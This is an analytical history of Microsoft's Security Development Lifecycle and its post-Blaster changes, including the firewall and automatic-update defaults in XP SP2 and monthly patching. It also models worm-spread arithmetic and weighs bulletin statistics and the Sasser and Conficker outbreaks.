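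The product team first fills in a questionnaire, stating, for instance, whether a component accepts connections from people who haven't logged in, which protocols the team has fuzzed, and why any code runs with full system rights. The reviewers then re-examine bugs that the team had decided were not security problems, and check the product for flaws found in earlier versions and in competitors' products. For a major release, they also attack the product themselves, sometimes with outside help. If they find many flaws, the team should not only fix them but also return to the phase that failed, because the review tests the earlier work and can't replace it.

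In 2005, this review took place two to six months before the software was finished. Microsoft's *Phase 5*, part of its 2012 guidance, tells teams to plan it four to six weeks before release and says it can take up to six weeks. On that later schedule, a serious finding would be much more likely to delay the product.

Before release, the team must also name people who can respond to a newly discovered flaw at any hour. After each flaw, specialists write a post-mortem recording whether the error was in the design or the code, which tests or tools could have caught it, and whether Microsoft needs to change its training or rules. Howard gives the example of a 2007 vulnerability in Microsoft's DNS server, the software that translates internet names into addresses. The code contained a buffer overrun, and the design let anonymous users reach a function that should have been limited to administrators.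 A perfect threat model could have prevented anonymous attacks even if nobody had found the overrun.

### Who has to follow the SDL?

Microsoft (2012) dates the mandatory policy to 2004, but Lipner and Howard wrote in March 2005 that the SDL "is becoming mandatory", so the company probably introduced it gradually. The policy covered software that handled personal or sensitive information, connected to a network, or was meant for businesses and other organisations. It excluded little besides stand-alone programs such as the *Magic School Bus* games for young children. By 2012 Microsoft had extended the policy to products aimed at children aged 13 and under.

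Microsoft updates the requirements twice a year. According to Microsoft's *Introduction* to the same guidance, the company publishes new requirements three months before they take effect so that teams can plan. A product must meet the requirements in force when its team registers it for review and, at release, every requirement more than a year old. The security team can add a requirement at any time if a new threat appears. In a service pack, however, the current requirements apply only to new features, so old code could remain in use for years without meeting them.

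Everyone who develops software under the SDL must take security training once a year, typically for half a day. Microsoft could not assume that new employees already knew the material. Howard complained that universities taught how security features such as encryption worked, but not how to write other features to withstand attack. The training is annual because the threats change. Lipner and Howard give the example of integer overflows, which had become much more important within four years. These are errors in which a number grows too large for the space that holds it.

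The central team was the Secure Windows Initiative, which had organised the 2002 push. It now wrote the SDL, ran the training, supplied the advisors, carried out the final reviews and investigated flaws after release. Lipner had told DevX that building security features was the job of other developers. By 2006 the team included in-house hackers, according to *Security Engineering in Windows Vista*, a conference talk by its manager, Lambert (2006). Microsoft deliberately kept the team small compared with its engineering staff, so the product teams still had to do most of the work.

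The team's position outside the product groups mattered as much as its expertise, because a product manager who reviews his own release is also trying to meet its deadline.

### Who decides when they disagree?

The 2012 guidance gives the fullest account of how Microsoft settles disputes. The company edited it for publication and warns that it is not an exact description of the internal process.

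A team that cannot meet a requirement asks its advisor for an exception, preferably long before the final review. The advisor can grant one if the overall risk is tolerable, and the team must then correct the problem in the next version. At the final review, the product passes, it passes with exceptions, or the advisor and the team fail to agree. If they fail to agree, the advisor cannot approve the product and the team cannot release it.

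The team must then either do the missing work or take the dispute to higher management. If it appeals, the team and its advisor write a report explaining the risk and the business reasons for accepting it. The report usually goes to the executive in charge of the business unit and the executive responsible for security and privacy across the company. A team that leaves out required documents fails the review immediately. So does a team that falsely claims to be exempt or to have passed, and Microsoft always reports such cases to senior executives.

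The security team can therefore stop a release, but executives can overrule it. This is still far more power than the security staff had in 2001, and it meets the definition of costly reform used here because someone outside the product team can hold up a launch. But that power depends heavily on what the executives want. In eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, Howard said the SDL had "1,000 percent buy-in" from the top. In January 2003, before the SDL existed, a critic named Cooper told Redmond Channel Partner that Gates and Mundie were serious about security, but that marketing still dominated Microsoft's culture. The best test would be how often the executives sided with the advisor, but neither the 2005 paper nor the 2012 guidance gives any figures.

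### Two flaws that tested the method

On 17 March 2003 Microsoft published bulletin MS03-007 about a buffer overrun in Windows 2000. Attackers were already exploiting it by sending requests to the web server through WebDAV, a feature for editing files on a server remotely. Microsoft (2003) warned that attackers could run their own code with full control of the machine.

Microsoft listed Windows Server 2003, which was to go on sale five weeks later, as unaffected. Several of the changes made in 2002 would also have limited the damage if the flaw had still been there:

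- Windows Server 2003 did not install the web server by default.
- If an administrator installed it, WebDAV stayed off and the server delivered only fixed pages, according to Microsoft's *Security Improvements*.
- The /GS option could have stopped the program before the attacker's code ran.
- Web applications ran under an account with limited rights.

This is the best argument for the SDL's assumption that some flaws will always survive, because the attacker would have had to get past several defences. However, the defences were not all independent. Litchfield, who had discovered the Slammer flaw, pointed out that this new flaw was in the core of Windows 2000 and that WebDAV was only one way to reach it. His company had found others, including web servers written in Java. On a machine running one of those, having Microsoft's web server and WebDAV off would not have helped. The new server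 had also faced few real attacks, since it was not yet on sale.

Four months later, Blaster exploited a flaw that the 2002 work had missed. Microsoft's *Security Bulletin* (2003) lists Windows Server 2003 among the affected systems. Developers had been trained, and the vulnerable code had gone through threat modeling, code review, analysis tools and the first Final Security Review without anyone noticing the problem. Redmond Channel Partner's *DCOM Hole That Enabled Blaster Wider Than Originally Thought* (2003) reported that Microsoft had to patch three more vulnerabilities in the same part of Windows in September, so missing the first was probably not just bad luck.

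But Blaster did not infect Windows Server 2003. In Microsoft's *Why Blaster did not infect Windows Server 2003*, Howard explains that the /GS check detected the overrun and Windows shut the RPC service down. The attack could still disable part of the server, but the worm could not use the machine to spread. The Sasser worm of 2004 did not affect Windows Server 2003 either, although the system contained the flaw the worm exploited. In Microsoft's *Why Sasser did not infect Windows Server 2003*, Howard argues that better code alone is not enough, because people will always write imperfect code.

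Blaster is therefore evidence against the review but for the protections that work even when nobody has found the flaw. A columnist in USENIX's *Musings* wrote at the time that Trustworthy Computing seemed to have had little effect, and blamed old code that Microsoft had carried from one version of Windows to the next. Howard later advised reviewing the oldest code first, which largely fits this diagnosis. We should be careful with both cases, since Howard helped design the method he was defending, and a few good examples can't show how often it worked.

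### Was it worth the trouble?

An obvious objection to the SDL was its cost. Lipner and Howard called it a major investment for Microsoft but wrote that it should not add "unreasonable costs" for other companies, and that the benefits of fewer patches and happier customers outweighed the expense. They gave no figures for the costs or the benefits. *A Decade of SDL* cites an estimate by the research firm Aberdeen Group that a security incident costs about $300,000 on average to deal with. Comparing that with the cost of the SDL would also require knowing how many incidents it had prevented, which Microsoft did not report.

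A process with so many documents and checks could also turn into paperwork. Lipner replied that Microsoft had tried to avoid "needless mandates" and had let business groups work in different ways. By 2007, anyone proposing an addition to the SDL also had to propose a way to automate it. Howard claimed that Microsoft would cut any part that proved useless. But in 2005 he and Lipner had written that Microsoft had not yet removed anything, though it could add new requirements every six months.

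Although the SDL also seemed to suit only very large companies, Howard said that it worked with any style of development and that a smaller company could begin by making one or more people responsible for security. Lipner (2010) said in a talk that the method could scale to organisations of any size, and he later advised companies to start with the steps that addressed their worst problems. In Microsoft's *Sharing Security for Developers Industrywide* (2008), Lipner announced a free guide to help companies assess their own practices and plan improvements. For teams that release software in short cycles called sprints, Microsoft separated the tasks they had to repeat in every cycle, listed in Microsoft's *Appendix P*, from those they had to do only once, such as naming a security expert.

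These replies are convincing for the technical steps. A company of ten people can ban dangerous functions, run a static analysis tool and turn off features that few customers use. The independent review is much harder to copy. Lipner and Howard considered a central security team critical and preferred an internal one, because its members needed frequent contact with developers and access to confidential information. If a small company's only security expert also helps to write the product, there is no independent expert to say that it isn't ready. Hiring a consultant for the final review would partly solve this problem, but a consultant cannot stop a release unless the owner has agreed in advance to allow it.

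### What the SDL requires today

Microsoft still uses the SDL and now says that all its development teams must follow it. It has five core phases (requirements, design, implementation, verification and release), each with mandatory checks and approvals, and two supporting activities. Teams still use threat models, manual code review, automatic tools and penetration testing. According to Microsoft's *Security development and operations overview*, new features and material changes must pass a final security and privacy review before release.

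## Why did firewalls and automatic patching become defaults only after Blaster?

The SDL improved software that Microsoft had yet to release, but Blaster infected computers already in use at home and at work. Many of them ran Windows XP, which came with a firewall and Automatic Updates, either of which could have kept Blaster out. But Microsoft had shipped the firewall switched off, and Automatic Updates, which could download and install patches by itself, installed nothing until the owner agreed.

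### Why XP's protections were off

A firewall that blocks unrequested connections also blocks some that the owner wants. Programs for sharing files, instant messaging or remote support wait for other computers to contact them, and they could stop working behind XP's original firewall. According to Microsoft, the owner had to enter each program's port numbers separately for every network connection to get it working again. This did not work for programs that kept changing ports.

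When a firewall breaks programs, users call for support, so a company that takes those calls has an obvious reason to prefer the firewall off. Some home users did have XP's firewall on, because the setup wizard for internet connections could enable it. The head of a small internet provider wrote on the mailing list of NANOG (2003), an association of network operators, that these customers' e-mail or web access would stop working after anywhere from two days to two months, and his company would then talk them through turning the firewall off. One provider's account can't show how common this was.

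Customers objected to automatic patching because they wanted control over their machines. Mike Nash of Microsoft's security business unit said that customers had told the company at the time of XP that they didn't want it putting things on their machines automatically (quoted from the *Washington Post* in MacDailyNews, *Microsoft considers making Windows software updates automatic via Internet by default*, 2003). *Tightening The Security Screws In Windows* (Seltzer, 2003) lists the updater's three settings: tell the owner about new patches, download them and then ask, or install them on a schedule.

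In August 2003, Steve Lipner defended leaving XP's firewall off by default, telling the *New York Times* that it was "probably the right decision when we shipped XP" and that times change. His defense is only partly convincing, because Microsoft already had a reason to protect people by default. In July 2001, months before XP went on sale, Code Red had spread through computers running Microsoft's IIS web server, and many of their owners did not know that IIS was running. The case for an updater that asked first was better, because customers had said they wanted one.

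### The decision of August 2003

NANOG's *Microsoft to ship new versions with firewall enabled* (2003), a discussion among network operators three days after Blaster appeared, summarises a *New York Times* report that Microsoft would turn the firewall on in new copies of both the business and consumer versions of XP. Russ Cooper, editor of the NTBugtraq security mailing list and a long-standing critic of Trustworthy Computing, told his readers that Microsoft had never before changed the defaults of an existing product. Until then, customers had waited for the next major version to get new defaults.

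The change did not help people who already owned XP. Microsoft bought newspaper advertisements to tell them about firewalls, patches and antivirus software, and put step-by-step instructions on a new web site, according to CRN's *Microsoft Mulls Security In Wake Of Worm*. Seltzer doubted that more education would work, since Blaster had succeeded despite a massive publicity campaign about the flaw. He cited a network administrator who had complained to eWeek that Microsoft should provide automatic patching for free, which it already did. If a professional hadn't heard of the feature, many home users probably hadn't either.

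Hall (2003) asked on the operators' mailing list why Microsoft didn't disable the weak services, since a firewall would make them unusable anyway. Disabling them would have been the better answer to Code Red. But Windows could not run without RPC, so Microsoft could defend against Blaster only by blocking outside connections to RPC.

Bekker reported that the firewall was already "fully enabled by default in Windows Server 2003", but this appears to be wrong. Microsoft's *Managing Resets, Startup, and Shutdown* describes the firewall as disabled by default on that system. Microsoft's *Internet Connection Firewall* tells administrators to enable it on computers connected directly to the internet, and notes that the original Web and Datacenter editions did not include it. The firewall was still not on by default in the first service pack, according to Microsoft's *Windows Firewall in Windows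 Server 2003 Service Pack 1*. This fits Howard's explanation that Blaster failed on Windows Server 2003 because of the /GS check, which would have had nothing to detect if a firewall had kept the worm from reaching RPC.

### Monthly patches

On 9 October 2003, Steve Ballmer announced that Microsoft would release its patches once a month. The company had tried to publish bulletins on Wednesdays, but it skipped weeks with nothing to release and put out urgent patches on other days. The first monthly batch, on 15 October, contained seven bulletins, five of them for critical flaws (Bekker 2003, *Microsoft Puts Out First Monthly Security Bulletin*). Later batches were to come on the second Tuesday of each month. Microsoft kept the right to release a patch for an especially severe flaw at any time.

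The schedule let administrators plan for a known date, gave them longer to test one batch of patches before the next arrived, and let them install several patches with a single restart. The known date also mattered because attackers study each patch to find the flaw it removes, as they had before Blaster. Administrators who are ready on the day have a better chance of installing the patch before attackers can exploit that flaw.

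The drawback was that finished patches had to wait. Microsoft published no regular bulletins for five weeks before the first batch, and Bekker suspected it had been saving bulletins up. A delay of a few weeks does little harm if nobody else knows of the flaw, but it leaves customers exposed if an attacker has found the flaw independently.

Ballmer also promised that by mid-2004 Microsoft would let customers remove any new patch that caused trouble, cut the number of restarts that patching required by 30 percent, and release a better free tool for distributing patches inside a company (Microsoft, 2003). The tool was late, and in September 2004 it still had no release date, though Microsoft had renamed it Windows Update Services.

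### What SP2 changed

Ballmer also announced Windows XP Service Pack 2 (SP2), a free update meant to protect computers even if a patch did not exist or the owner had not installed it. The update, which Microsoft planned for the first half of 2004 and released that August, changed the defaults for people who already owned XP.

| | Windows XP before SP2 | Windows XP with SP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Off unless the owner or a setup wizard turned it on | On for every network connection |
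| Starting the computer | The network could start before the firewall | A basic filter works from the start |
| Anonymous calls from other computers | Accepted if the program allowed them | Refused, with some exceptions |
| Messenger, a little-used service for network messages | Started automatically | Disabled |
| Main RPC service | Ran with full control of the machine | Runs with limited rights |
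| Automatic Updates | Off until the owner turned it on | The owner has to answer a question about it |

The firewall kept a record of the connections that the computer had started. It dropped incoming data unless the data answered one of the computer's own requests or the owner had made an exception. Owners could now make exceptions more easily, by naming a program instead of its port numbers, and could limit them to nearby computers. Another mode allowed no exceptions and was meant for hotels, airports, or an office in the middle of an outbreak. However, the firewall let almost all outgoing traffic through, so it could not stop an infected computer from attacking others.

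The limits on remote calls were a second defence in case an attacker got past the firewall. Blaster's flaw was in DCOM, a system built on top of RPC. *Part 2* of Microsoft's guide to SP2 (Andersen and Abella, 2004) explains that a standard XP installation contained about 150 components that programs could call through DCOM. Many accepted calls without checking the caller's identity, and administrators had no practical way to find out which. SP2 added one check for the whole computer. Whatever a component's own settings allowed, Windows would refuse anonymous calls from other machines, and only an administrator could start a component remotely. Redmond Channel Partner's *XP SP2* (2004) suggests comparing the two versions with a tool that lists a computer's RPC services, which got the full list from ordinary XP and "Access Denied" from SP2.

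SP2's memory protection, Data Execution Prevention, was aimed at buffer overruns. It marks areas of memory that should hold only data, and a processor that supports the feature will not run anything in them as instructions. An attacker may still be able to overrun a buffer and crash the program, but has a harder time taking control. Like /GS, this can work against flaws nobody has found, though in 2004 many computers lacked such a processor.

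Security Center, a new control panel, checked whether the computer had a firewall, current antivirus software and automatic updates, and showed a red shield if one was missing. It had no antivirus program of its own.

Microsoft let owners choose whether to turn on automatic updates instead of making them a true default. *Windows XP Service Pack 2* (Webber, 2005) describes a screen that appeared after installation with two choices, "Help protect my PC by turning on Automatic Updates" and "Not right now". Owners who declined could expect reminders from Security Center. For those who accepted, Windows installed patches on a schedule and notified them only if the computer had to restart. Windows also made installing any waiting patches the default choice at shutdown.

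### The arithmetic of a worm

A firewall protects its owner, but it also protects other people, because a worm spreads more slowly when it finds fewer victims. A short formula shows by how much. Suppose a worm picks internet addresses at random. There were 2³² possible addresses, about 4.3 billion. If *V* of them belong to vulnerable machines that the worm can reach, each attempt succeeds with probability *V*/2³². A copy of the worm that makes *s* attempts a second therefore infects new machines at the rate

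*K* = *s* × *V* / 2³²

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, use this rate in a model of Code Red. If *a* is the share of vulnerable machines already infected, it grows according to

d*a*/d*t* = *K* *a* (1 − *a*)

The factor (1 − *a*) accounts for attempts on machines that are already infected, which have no effect. At first almost no machines are infected, so this factor is close to 1 and growth is exponential, with a doubling time of ln 2/*K*, or about 0.693/*K*.

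Each copy of Slammer made about 4,000 attempts a second (*s*), and about 75,000 machines were vulnerable (*V*). Multiplying these and dividing by 2³² gives *K* ≈ 0.07 a second, so the doubling time should be 0.693/0.07, or about 9.9 seconds. Moore and colleagues measured 8.5 seconds, give or take one. The figures would match if about 88,000 machines had been vulnerable, which is plausible because 75,000 was a minimum count. They also reported that each copy infected about 7 machines a minute. That seems to be the number of doublings in a minute (60/8.5), since a doubling time of 8.5 seconds corresponds to only about 4.9 new infections per copy per minute.

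Now suppose that firewalls hide nine of every ten vulnerable machines, and that the worm starts from a single computer:

| | 75,000 machines reachable | 7,500 machines reachable |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 9.9 seconds | 99 seconds |
| Infected machines after one minute | about 66 | 1 or 2 |
| Time to infect 90 percent of reachable machines | 3.2 minutes | 26.5 minutes |

With a tenth as many victims, the worm would also have taken ten times as long to double. But a worm that spread in 26 minutes would still have been too fast for most people to respond, since many network operators took up to an hour to block Slammer's port. The real worm took about ten minutes, rather than three, to reach 90 percent of its victims because its own traffic clogged the network.

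Slammer is useful here only because researchers measured both its speed and its victims. It mainly attacked database servers, and the Windows XP firewall would not have stopped it. A desktop firewall would have mattered much more against Blaster. If firewalls had shielded nine in ten of Blaster's potential victims, its early doubling time would have risen from about nine minutes to about 90. This estimate is rough because Blaster sometimes tried neighbouring addresses instead of choosing at random.

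Code Red partly tests the formula. Staniford and his co-authors estimated that each infected server found 1.8 others an hour on 19 July 2001, but only 0.7 when the same worm returned on 1 August. Because the program had not changed, they concluded that fewer than 40 percent of the vulnerable machines were left. The survey by Moore, Shannon and claffy found that owners had patched only about a third by then. Some of the unpatched machines may have been switched off or behind new filters, or the estimates may be imprecise, but in both studies the worm spread more slowly when fewer machines were vulnerable.

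The firewall and patches reduced *V*. SP2 also reduced *s* by limiting how quickly a computer could attempt new connections. MC Press Online's *Windows XP SP2* reports that Microsoft thought the only likely side effect would be slowing some security tools, such as port scanners. The limit would have hindered worms like Code Red and Blaster, but not one like Slammer, which sent its packets without opening a connection.

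The model leaves out private networks, where a worm can spread quickly once it is inside. Microsoft's guidance gives the example of an employee whose laptop catches a worm at home and carries it past the company's firewall the next morning. This risk was the reason for running a firewall on every office computer as well, although the new defaults also caused the most trouble in offices.

### What SP2 cost

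Microsoft warned developers before the release that SP2 would cause major disruption unless they adapted their programs, according to Internet News' *Microsoft*. Andersen and Abella list 15 of Microsoft's own administrative tools that could fail when used on a remote computer, because the firewall blocked the port they needed. If employees installed SP2 themselves, their office might be unable to manage those computers until someone changed the firewall's settings.

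In CISA's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2*, the United States government's computer emergency team recommended SP2 but told users to back up important data and check with their computer's manufacturer first. Webber gives two estimates of how often installation went wrong. In an online poll by the SANS Internet Storm Center, 62 percent of respondents reported no problems or only small ones by late December 2004, while 25 percent reported major ones. About half of those with major problems said they had to rebuild their systems. The poll probably overstates the problems, because people whose computers have just failed are more likely to respond. The research firm AssetMetrix estimated that about one user in ten would have problems. Even at that lower rate, an update that Microsoft had distributed more than 100 million times by January 2005 would have caused trouble on millions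 of machines.

It is harder to establish how much SP2 disrupted other work inside Microsoft. SP2 came out later than planned, and Petri's *Why You Shouldn’t Disable the Firewall in Windows Server* claims that the security work temporarily froze development of the next Windows, later called Vista. But the article attributes the freeze to Service Pack 2 for Windows Server 2003, apparently confusing it with the one for XP, so it is weak evidence. The broken programs are better documented. Microsoft knew in advance that programs would break and turned the firewall on anyway, which it had been unwilling to do in 2001.

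### The argument over automatic updates

While Microsoft was considering making automatic patching a default, users and security experts argued about whether Microsoft should have that much control. Blaster changed some minds, including Bruce Schneier's. In January 2002 he had opposed introducing automatic updates before they were safe. In August 2003 he told the *Washington Post*, in *Microsoft Weighs Automatic Security Updates as a Default* (2003), that he had been a "fierce enemy" of the feature but now thought it was great, because it would reach the many internet users who had little technical knowledge. He still disliked the loss of control but called it a worthwhile trade.

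The objection about consent was the easiest to answer. Lipner told eWeek, for its editorial *A Default to Safety* (2003), that people would be able to turn automatic updating off. Microsoft intended the new default for homes and small businesses, because large companies wanted to test patches before installing them. Seltzer was less willing to exempt companies. Many had not applied the Blaster patch after four weeks of urgent warnings, and he wondered whether they also needed to be forced.

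Smith (2003) argued in *Windows Update* that if Microsoft could install software on hundreds of millions of computers within a day or two, anyone who took over the update service could do the same. Russ Cooper (2003) replied that automatic updates would leave far fewer machines for malicious software to infect. Both were right. Malicious software was already causing damage every few months, while a takeover of the update service was less likely but could have been much worse. A default firewall doesn't carry the takeover risk, since it gives nobody a way to install software.

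Faulty patches were a more ordinary concern. Warren (2003) cited Microsoft's record of patches that caused new problems, and feared that easy repairs would let the company keep writing bad code. In another reply, Gideon (2003) quoted a *Washington Post* columnist who thought a PC was far more likely to be attacked if left unpatched than to be wrecked by a patch. This was probably true of most home computers after Blaster, although the columnist offered no figures. But a bad automatic patch would reach everyone at once, and eWeek's editors wanted Microsoft to triple its testing first.

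Bekker (2003), in *7 Microsoft Security Bulletins Updated*, reports that a patch in Microsoft's first monthly batch broke applications in some non-English versions of Windows. Microsoft identified the problem and revised the bulletin within a week. If every affected computer had installed the patch automatically on the first day, those applications could have stayed broken for up to a week.

Dial-up users were another difficulty. Their machines spread worms like any others, but Seltzer feared that downloading megabytes of patches would tie up their connections. *Part 6* of the same guide (Andersen and Abella, 2004) describes how Microsoft improved the updater for them. It resumed interrupted downloads, fetched only the parts of a file that had changed, and gave an urgent patch priority over a large service pack. SP2 itself was still about 75 megabytes for a home user, so Microsoft also mailed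 it on a free CD.

eWeek also warned Microsoft not to use updates to change its licence terms without giving the user a chance to click "OK". SP2 did ask, because its installer showed the owner an additional licence to accept. On company networks that used Windows Update Services, however, administrators accepted licence terms on behalf of everyone else. This is reasonable if the company owns the computers, but it does mean that the person using the machine may never see the terms.

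SP2 would not install on illegitimate copies of Windows XP, according to Webber. Microsoft's refusal was understandable, because free improvements would make copying its software more attractive. But the worm formula includes every vulnerable machine a worm can reach, whether or not its owner has paid for Windows. By leaving those machines without the new protections, Microsoft also left its paying customers more exposed to worms.

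## Did the reforms make Windows safer?

Microsoft's main evidence that its reforms worked was a fall in the number of security bulletins. In spring 2004 Howard, writing for Microsoft, quoted figures that Gates had just sent to customers. eWeek reported more figures a year later, when Lipner and Howard published their paper on the SDL.

| What Microsoft counted | Period | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
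| Critical or important bulletins, Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003 | First 320 days on sale | 40 | 9 | 78% |
| The same two systems, as eWeek reported them | First year on sale | 62 | 24 | 61% |
| Bulletins for SQL Server 2000 | 15 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 13 | 3 | 77% |
| Bulletins for Exchange 2000, an e-mail server | 21 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 7 | 1 | 86% |
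| Bulletins for all products | 2002 and 2004 (51 in 2003) | 72 | 45 | 38% |

"Critical" and "important" are the two highest of Microsoft's four severity ratings. eWeek also wrote that the numbers for SQL Server and Exchange were "the same", but they can't have been 62 and 24, because Gates's figures for both products are much smaller. Lipner and Howard compared the 24 months before and after the service pack for SQL Server, and the 18 months before and after it for Exchange. They found the results encouraging but thought it was too early to claim that the SDL had improved security.

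The two Windows rows are inconsistent. For both to be right, Microsoft would have had to publish 15 more serious bulletins for Windows Server 2003 in the last six weeks of its first year. It published only four bulletins for all its products in those weeks, on 13 April 2004, but they covered about 20 vulnerabilities. So 62 and 24 are probably counts of vulnerabilities, although the paper calls them bulletins. This would also fit Howard's statement in an interview with Microsoft (2005) that the new server had 63 percent fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in its first year.

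Microsoft rated the severity of its own flaws, and in 2000 its scale had only three levels. Howard told critics in Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) that the company had re-rated the old bulletins under the new rules. Outsiders had to trust its judgement on this, but different ratings would probably not explain such a large fall.

The total for all products is the weakest evidence among these figures. It mixes software that had gone through a security push with software that had not, and it didn't stay low. Microsoft issued 78 bulletins in 2006 and 106 in 2010, according to its bulletin numbers. That year Microsoft (2010) reposted a Network World interview headlined with advice not to judge the company's security by the number of bulletins. In the interview, Lipner said the SDL's biggest benefit was making exploitable vulnerabilities less common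 in newer products. The headline's advice was sensible, but it also means that the falling totals of 2002 to 2004 are poor evidence of better security.

### An outside check

A bulletin can cover more than one flaw, so Microsoft could have lowered its bulletin count by putting more flaws into each one. We can test this for SQL Server, because *Which database is more secure?* (Litchfield, 2006) lists the flaws that outside researchers reported and Microsoft fixed between December 2000 and November 2006.

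Litchfield's list agrees with Microsoft's count. Service Pack 3 came out in January 2003, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *SP3 Posted for SQL Server 2000* (2003). Litchfield lists 11 bulletins in the 15 months before it and one in the 15 months after. He left out bulletins about a set of data-access components because the components belong to Windows. There were two of these bulletins in each period, and adding them gives Microsoft's totals of 13 and 3.

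Bundling several flaws into one bulletin made the improvement look smaller. Litchfield lists 45 flaws for the earlier period, 15 of them in a single bulletin, and three for the later one. The number of flaws therefore fell by 93 percent, compared with 77 percent for bulletins.

Litchfield knew of no announced flaws in SQL Server 2005, one of the first products to go through the whole SDL, after it had been on sale for a year. Because it was a new version, its record is hard to attribute to researchers having already found most of the flaws in an ageing product by 2003. Researchers were also still interested in databases. Litchfield's list for Oracle, Microsoft's main competitor, has about 20 flaws before 2003 and more than 200 after.

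A book on database security excerpted by O'Reilly calls comparing such figures "almost entirely pointless", because researchers examine some products much more closely than others. The objection is weaker for a comparison of SQL Server and Oracle, which the book says had probably received the most attention.

Litchfield was not fully independent either. His company took part in Microsoft's SDL, as Matthew Conover of the security firm Symantec had pointed out. *Which is more secure?* (Litchfield, 2006) was a reply to Conover. A list of public reports would omit any flaws that Litchfield's company found privately for Microsoft. But if Microsoft removed those flaws before release, its customers were still safer.

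The evidence for Windows itself is more mixed. Lipner and Howard report that the new version of IIS, the web server that Code Red had attacked, needed one security bulletin in two years, for a component that was off by default. But in April 2007, only a few months after Windows Vista went on sale to the public, Microsoft had to patch a buffer overrun in its animated cursors. Redmond Magazine's *Why Vista Was Vulnerable* (2007) reports that the faulty code dated from Windows 2000, before the SDL. Microsoft had fuzz-tested the code extensively, but Howard explained in Computerworld's *Microsoft explains how the ANI bug got baked into Vista* that none of the test files contained the repeated record that triggered the flaw.

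### What changed for users

Fewer flaws help users only if attacks do less damage. The first major test after Blaster was Sasser, a worm that began spreading at the end of April 2004, 17 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. Sasser disrupted company networks around the world, and Britain's coastguard had to go back to paper maps.

Debby Fry Wilson of the Microsoft Security Response Center said that recovery from the Sasser worm took five days, compared with 38 for Blaster (Naraine, *Sasser*, 2005). She did not explain how Microsoft measured recovery. Wilson credited the faster recovery to better preparation. Her team had published instructions within three hours and then offered a tool that removed the worm with a click. SP2 can't have been the reason, because Microsoft released it three months after Sasser.

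*Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* (Naraine, 2005) reports that Microsoft's malicious software removal tool, which the company distributed with its monthly patches, was still removing 500 to 800 copies of Blaster a day. About 79 percent of the removals were on the original version of Windows XP and 21 percent were on machines with Service Pack 1. The tool removed almost no copies from machines with Service Pack 2, and the pattern for Sasser was similar.

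These figures can't show that the firewall was responsible. SP2 included the earlier patches for Blaster and Sasser, so a computer with SP2 would have been safe from both worms even with its firewall off. Microsoft's Jason Garms believed that many of the remaining infections came from people who had reinstalled Windows from their original disc, which brought the flaw back.

The evidence on automatic patching is better. *Planet Scale Software Updates* (Gkantsidis, Karagiannis and colleagues, 2006) examined the records of Windows Update, which served about 300 million computers. Among people who downloaded SP2 in the days after its release in August 2004, fewer than 5 percent had the latest patches, and 60 percent were still updating from the original version of XP. In January 2006, more than 90 percent of the computers that checked for updates had every security patch. Microsoft released a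 new patch during that study, and within two days fewer than 20 percent of the computers still needed it.

If a new patch reached four-fifths of vulnerable machines in two days, the number of machines infected by a worm that picks addresses at random would take five times as long to double. Blaster and Sasser appeared more than two weeks after their patches, so patching at that rate would have protected most vulnerable machines before either worm appeared. Owners had patched far more slowly than that against Code Red and Slammer.

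The change between 2004 and 2006 was large, although the comparison exaggerates it. The 2004 sample came from one download server and consisted of people who had fetched SP2 by hand, so it probably left out many who already used automatic updates. The 2006 figures include only computers that contacted the service, so they miss owners who had turned it off. Uptake also varied by country. Gkantsidis and colleagues found that for a patch from June 2005, about 90 percent of users in the United States and Japan were updating from the version just before it, but only 50 to 70 percent in China and France.

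### Why did the big worms stop?

A year after Sasser, no comparable worm had appeared. Wilson partly credited SP2's firewall and automatic updates, which she said 200 million consumers were using. Marc Maiffret of eEye disagreed and said that nobody had decided to write one. He counted about five major worms in the previous five years, so a year without one was not unusual.

He was right that a single year without a major worm could be luck. If major worms arrive at random, once a year on average, the chance of a year without any is 37 percent. But the next worm on Blaster's scale, Conficker, did not appear until November 2008, four and a half years after Sasser, and at the old rate the chance of a gap that long is about 1 percent. This estimate is rough because worm authors copy one another, so outbreaks are not independent, but luck is still a poor explanation for the whole gap. A smaller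 worm called Zotob did spread in August 2005, mainly on Windows 2000, which lacked SP2's protections.

The SDL can't explain much of it either, because worm authors still had many flaws to exploit. The analyst Michael Cherry noted that in the year after Sasser, Microsoft issued 32 critical bulletins for flaws that attackers could exploit without any action by the user.

Maiffret attributed the lull in worms to a change in attackers' motives. A worm that causes chaos makes people patch, which is bad for criminals who want to keep using the same flaws. This plausibly explains much of the lull, and it means that users did not become safer in proportion to the drop in worms. Jon Olstik of the Enterprise Strategy Group, a research firm, pointed out that spyware, e-mail attacks and identity theft were as painful as ever. But the firewall may have caused part of the shift to these attacks, because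 attackers who can't reach a computer's open ports have to trick its owner into opening a file or visiting a web page.

Home routers are another possible reason. A typical router lets several computers share one internet connection and blocks unrequested connections from outside, much as SP2's firewall does. Seltzer (2008) argued in *Are We Ready for the Windows Server Worm?* that the real difference since the early worms was firewalls, including home routers and company firewalls as well as Microsoft's, and that patching had improved but mattered less. None of the figures separate the effect of SP2 from that of routers, which weren't part of Microsoft's reforms. Unlike a home router, SP2 also protected laptops away from home.

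### Conficker, 2008

On 23 October 2008 Microsoft broke its monthly schedule to patch a flaw in the Windows service that shares files and printers. Attackers were already using the flaw against selected targets. The Conficker worm began to exploit it about four weeks later and soon infected millions of computers, according to estimates. Its victims included the French navy, Britain's Ministry of Defence and hospitals in Sheffield.

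The SDL had failed to find the flaw. Michael Howard wrote on the day of the patch that code review, analysis tools and fuzz testing had all missed it, and that fuzz testing should have caught it. The programmers had used one of the safer copying functions the SDL recommends, but the surrounding code gave it the wrong size for the destination. The /GS check didn't stop the attack because the overrun started in front of the memory the check was meant to protect.

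Other defences worked, but only in the newest systems, Windows Vista and Windows Server 2008. By default, these required a login before anyone could reach the faulty code. They also placed programs at unpredictable memory addresses, which made an overrun harder to exploit. Microsoft therefore rated the flaw "important" on those two systems but "critical" on Windows 2000, XP and Server 2003.

Howard concluded that the SDL had "categorically" not failed, because it aimed both to reduce the number of flaws and to limit the harm from those that remained. This is a fair defence of Vista. It is a weaker defence of Windows Server 2003, which had been Microsoft's showcase for the early SDL, because an attacker could take control of that system without a password.

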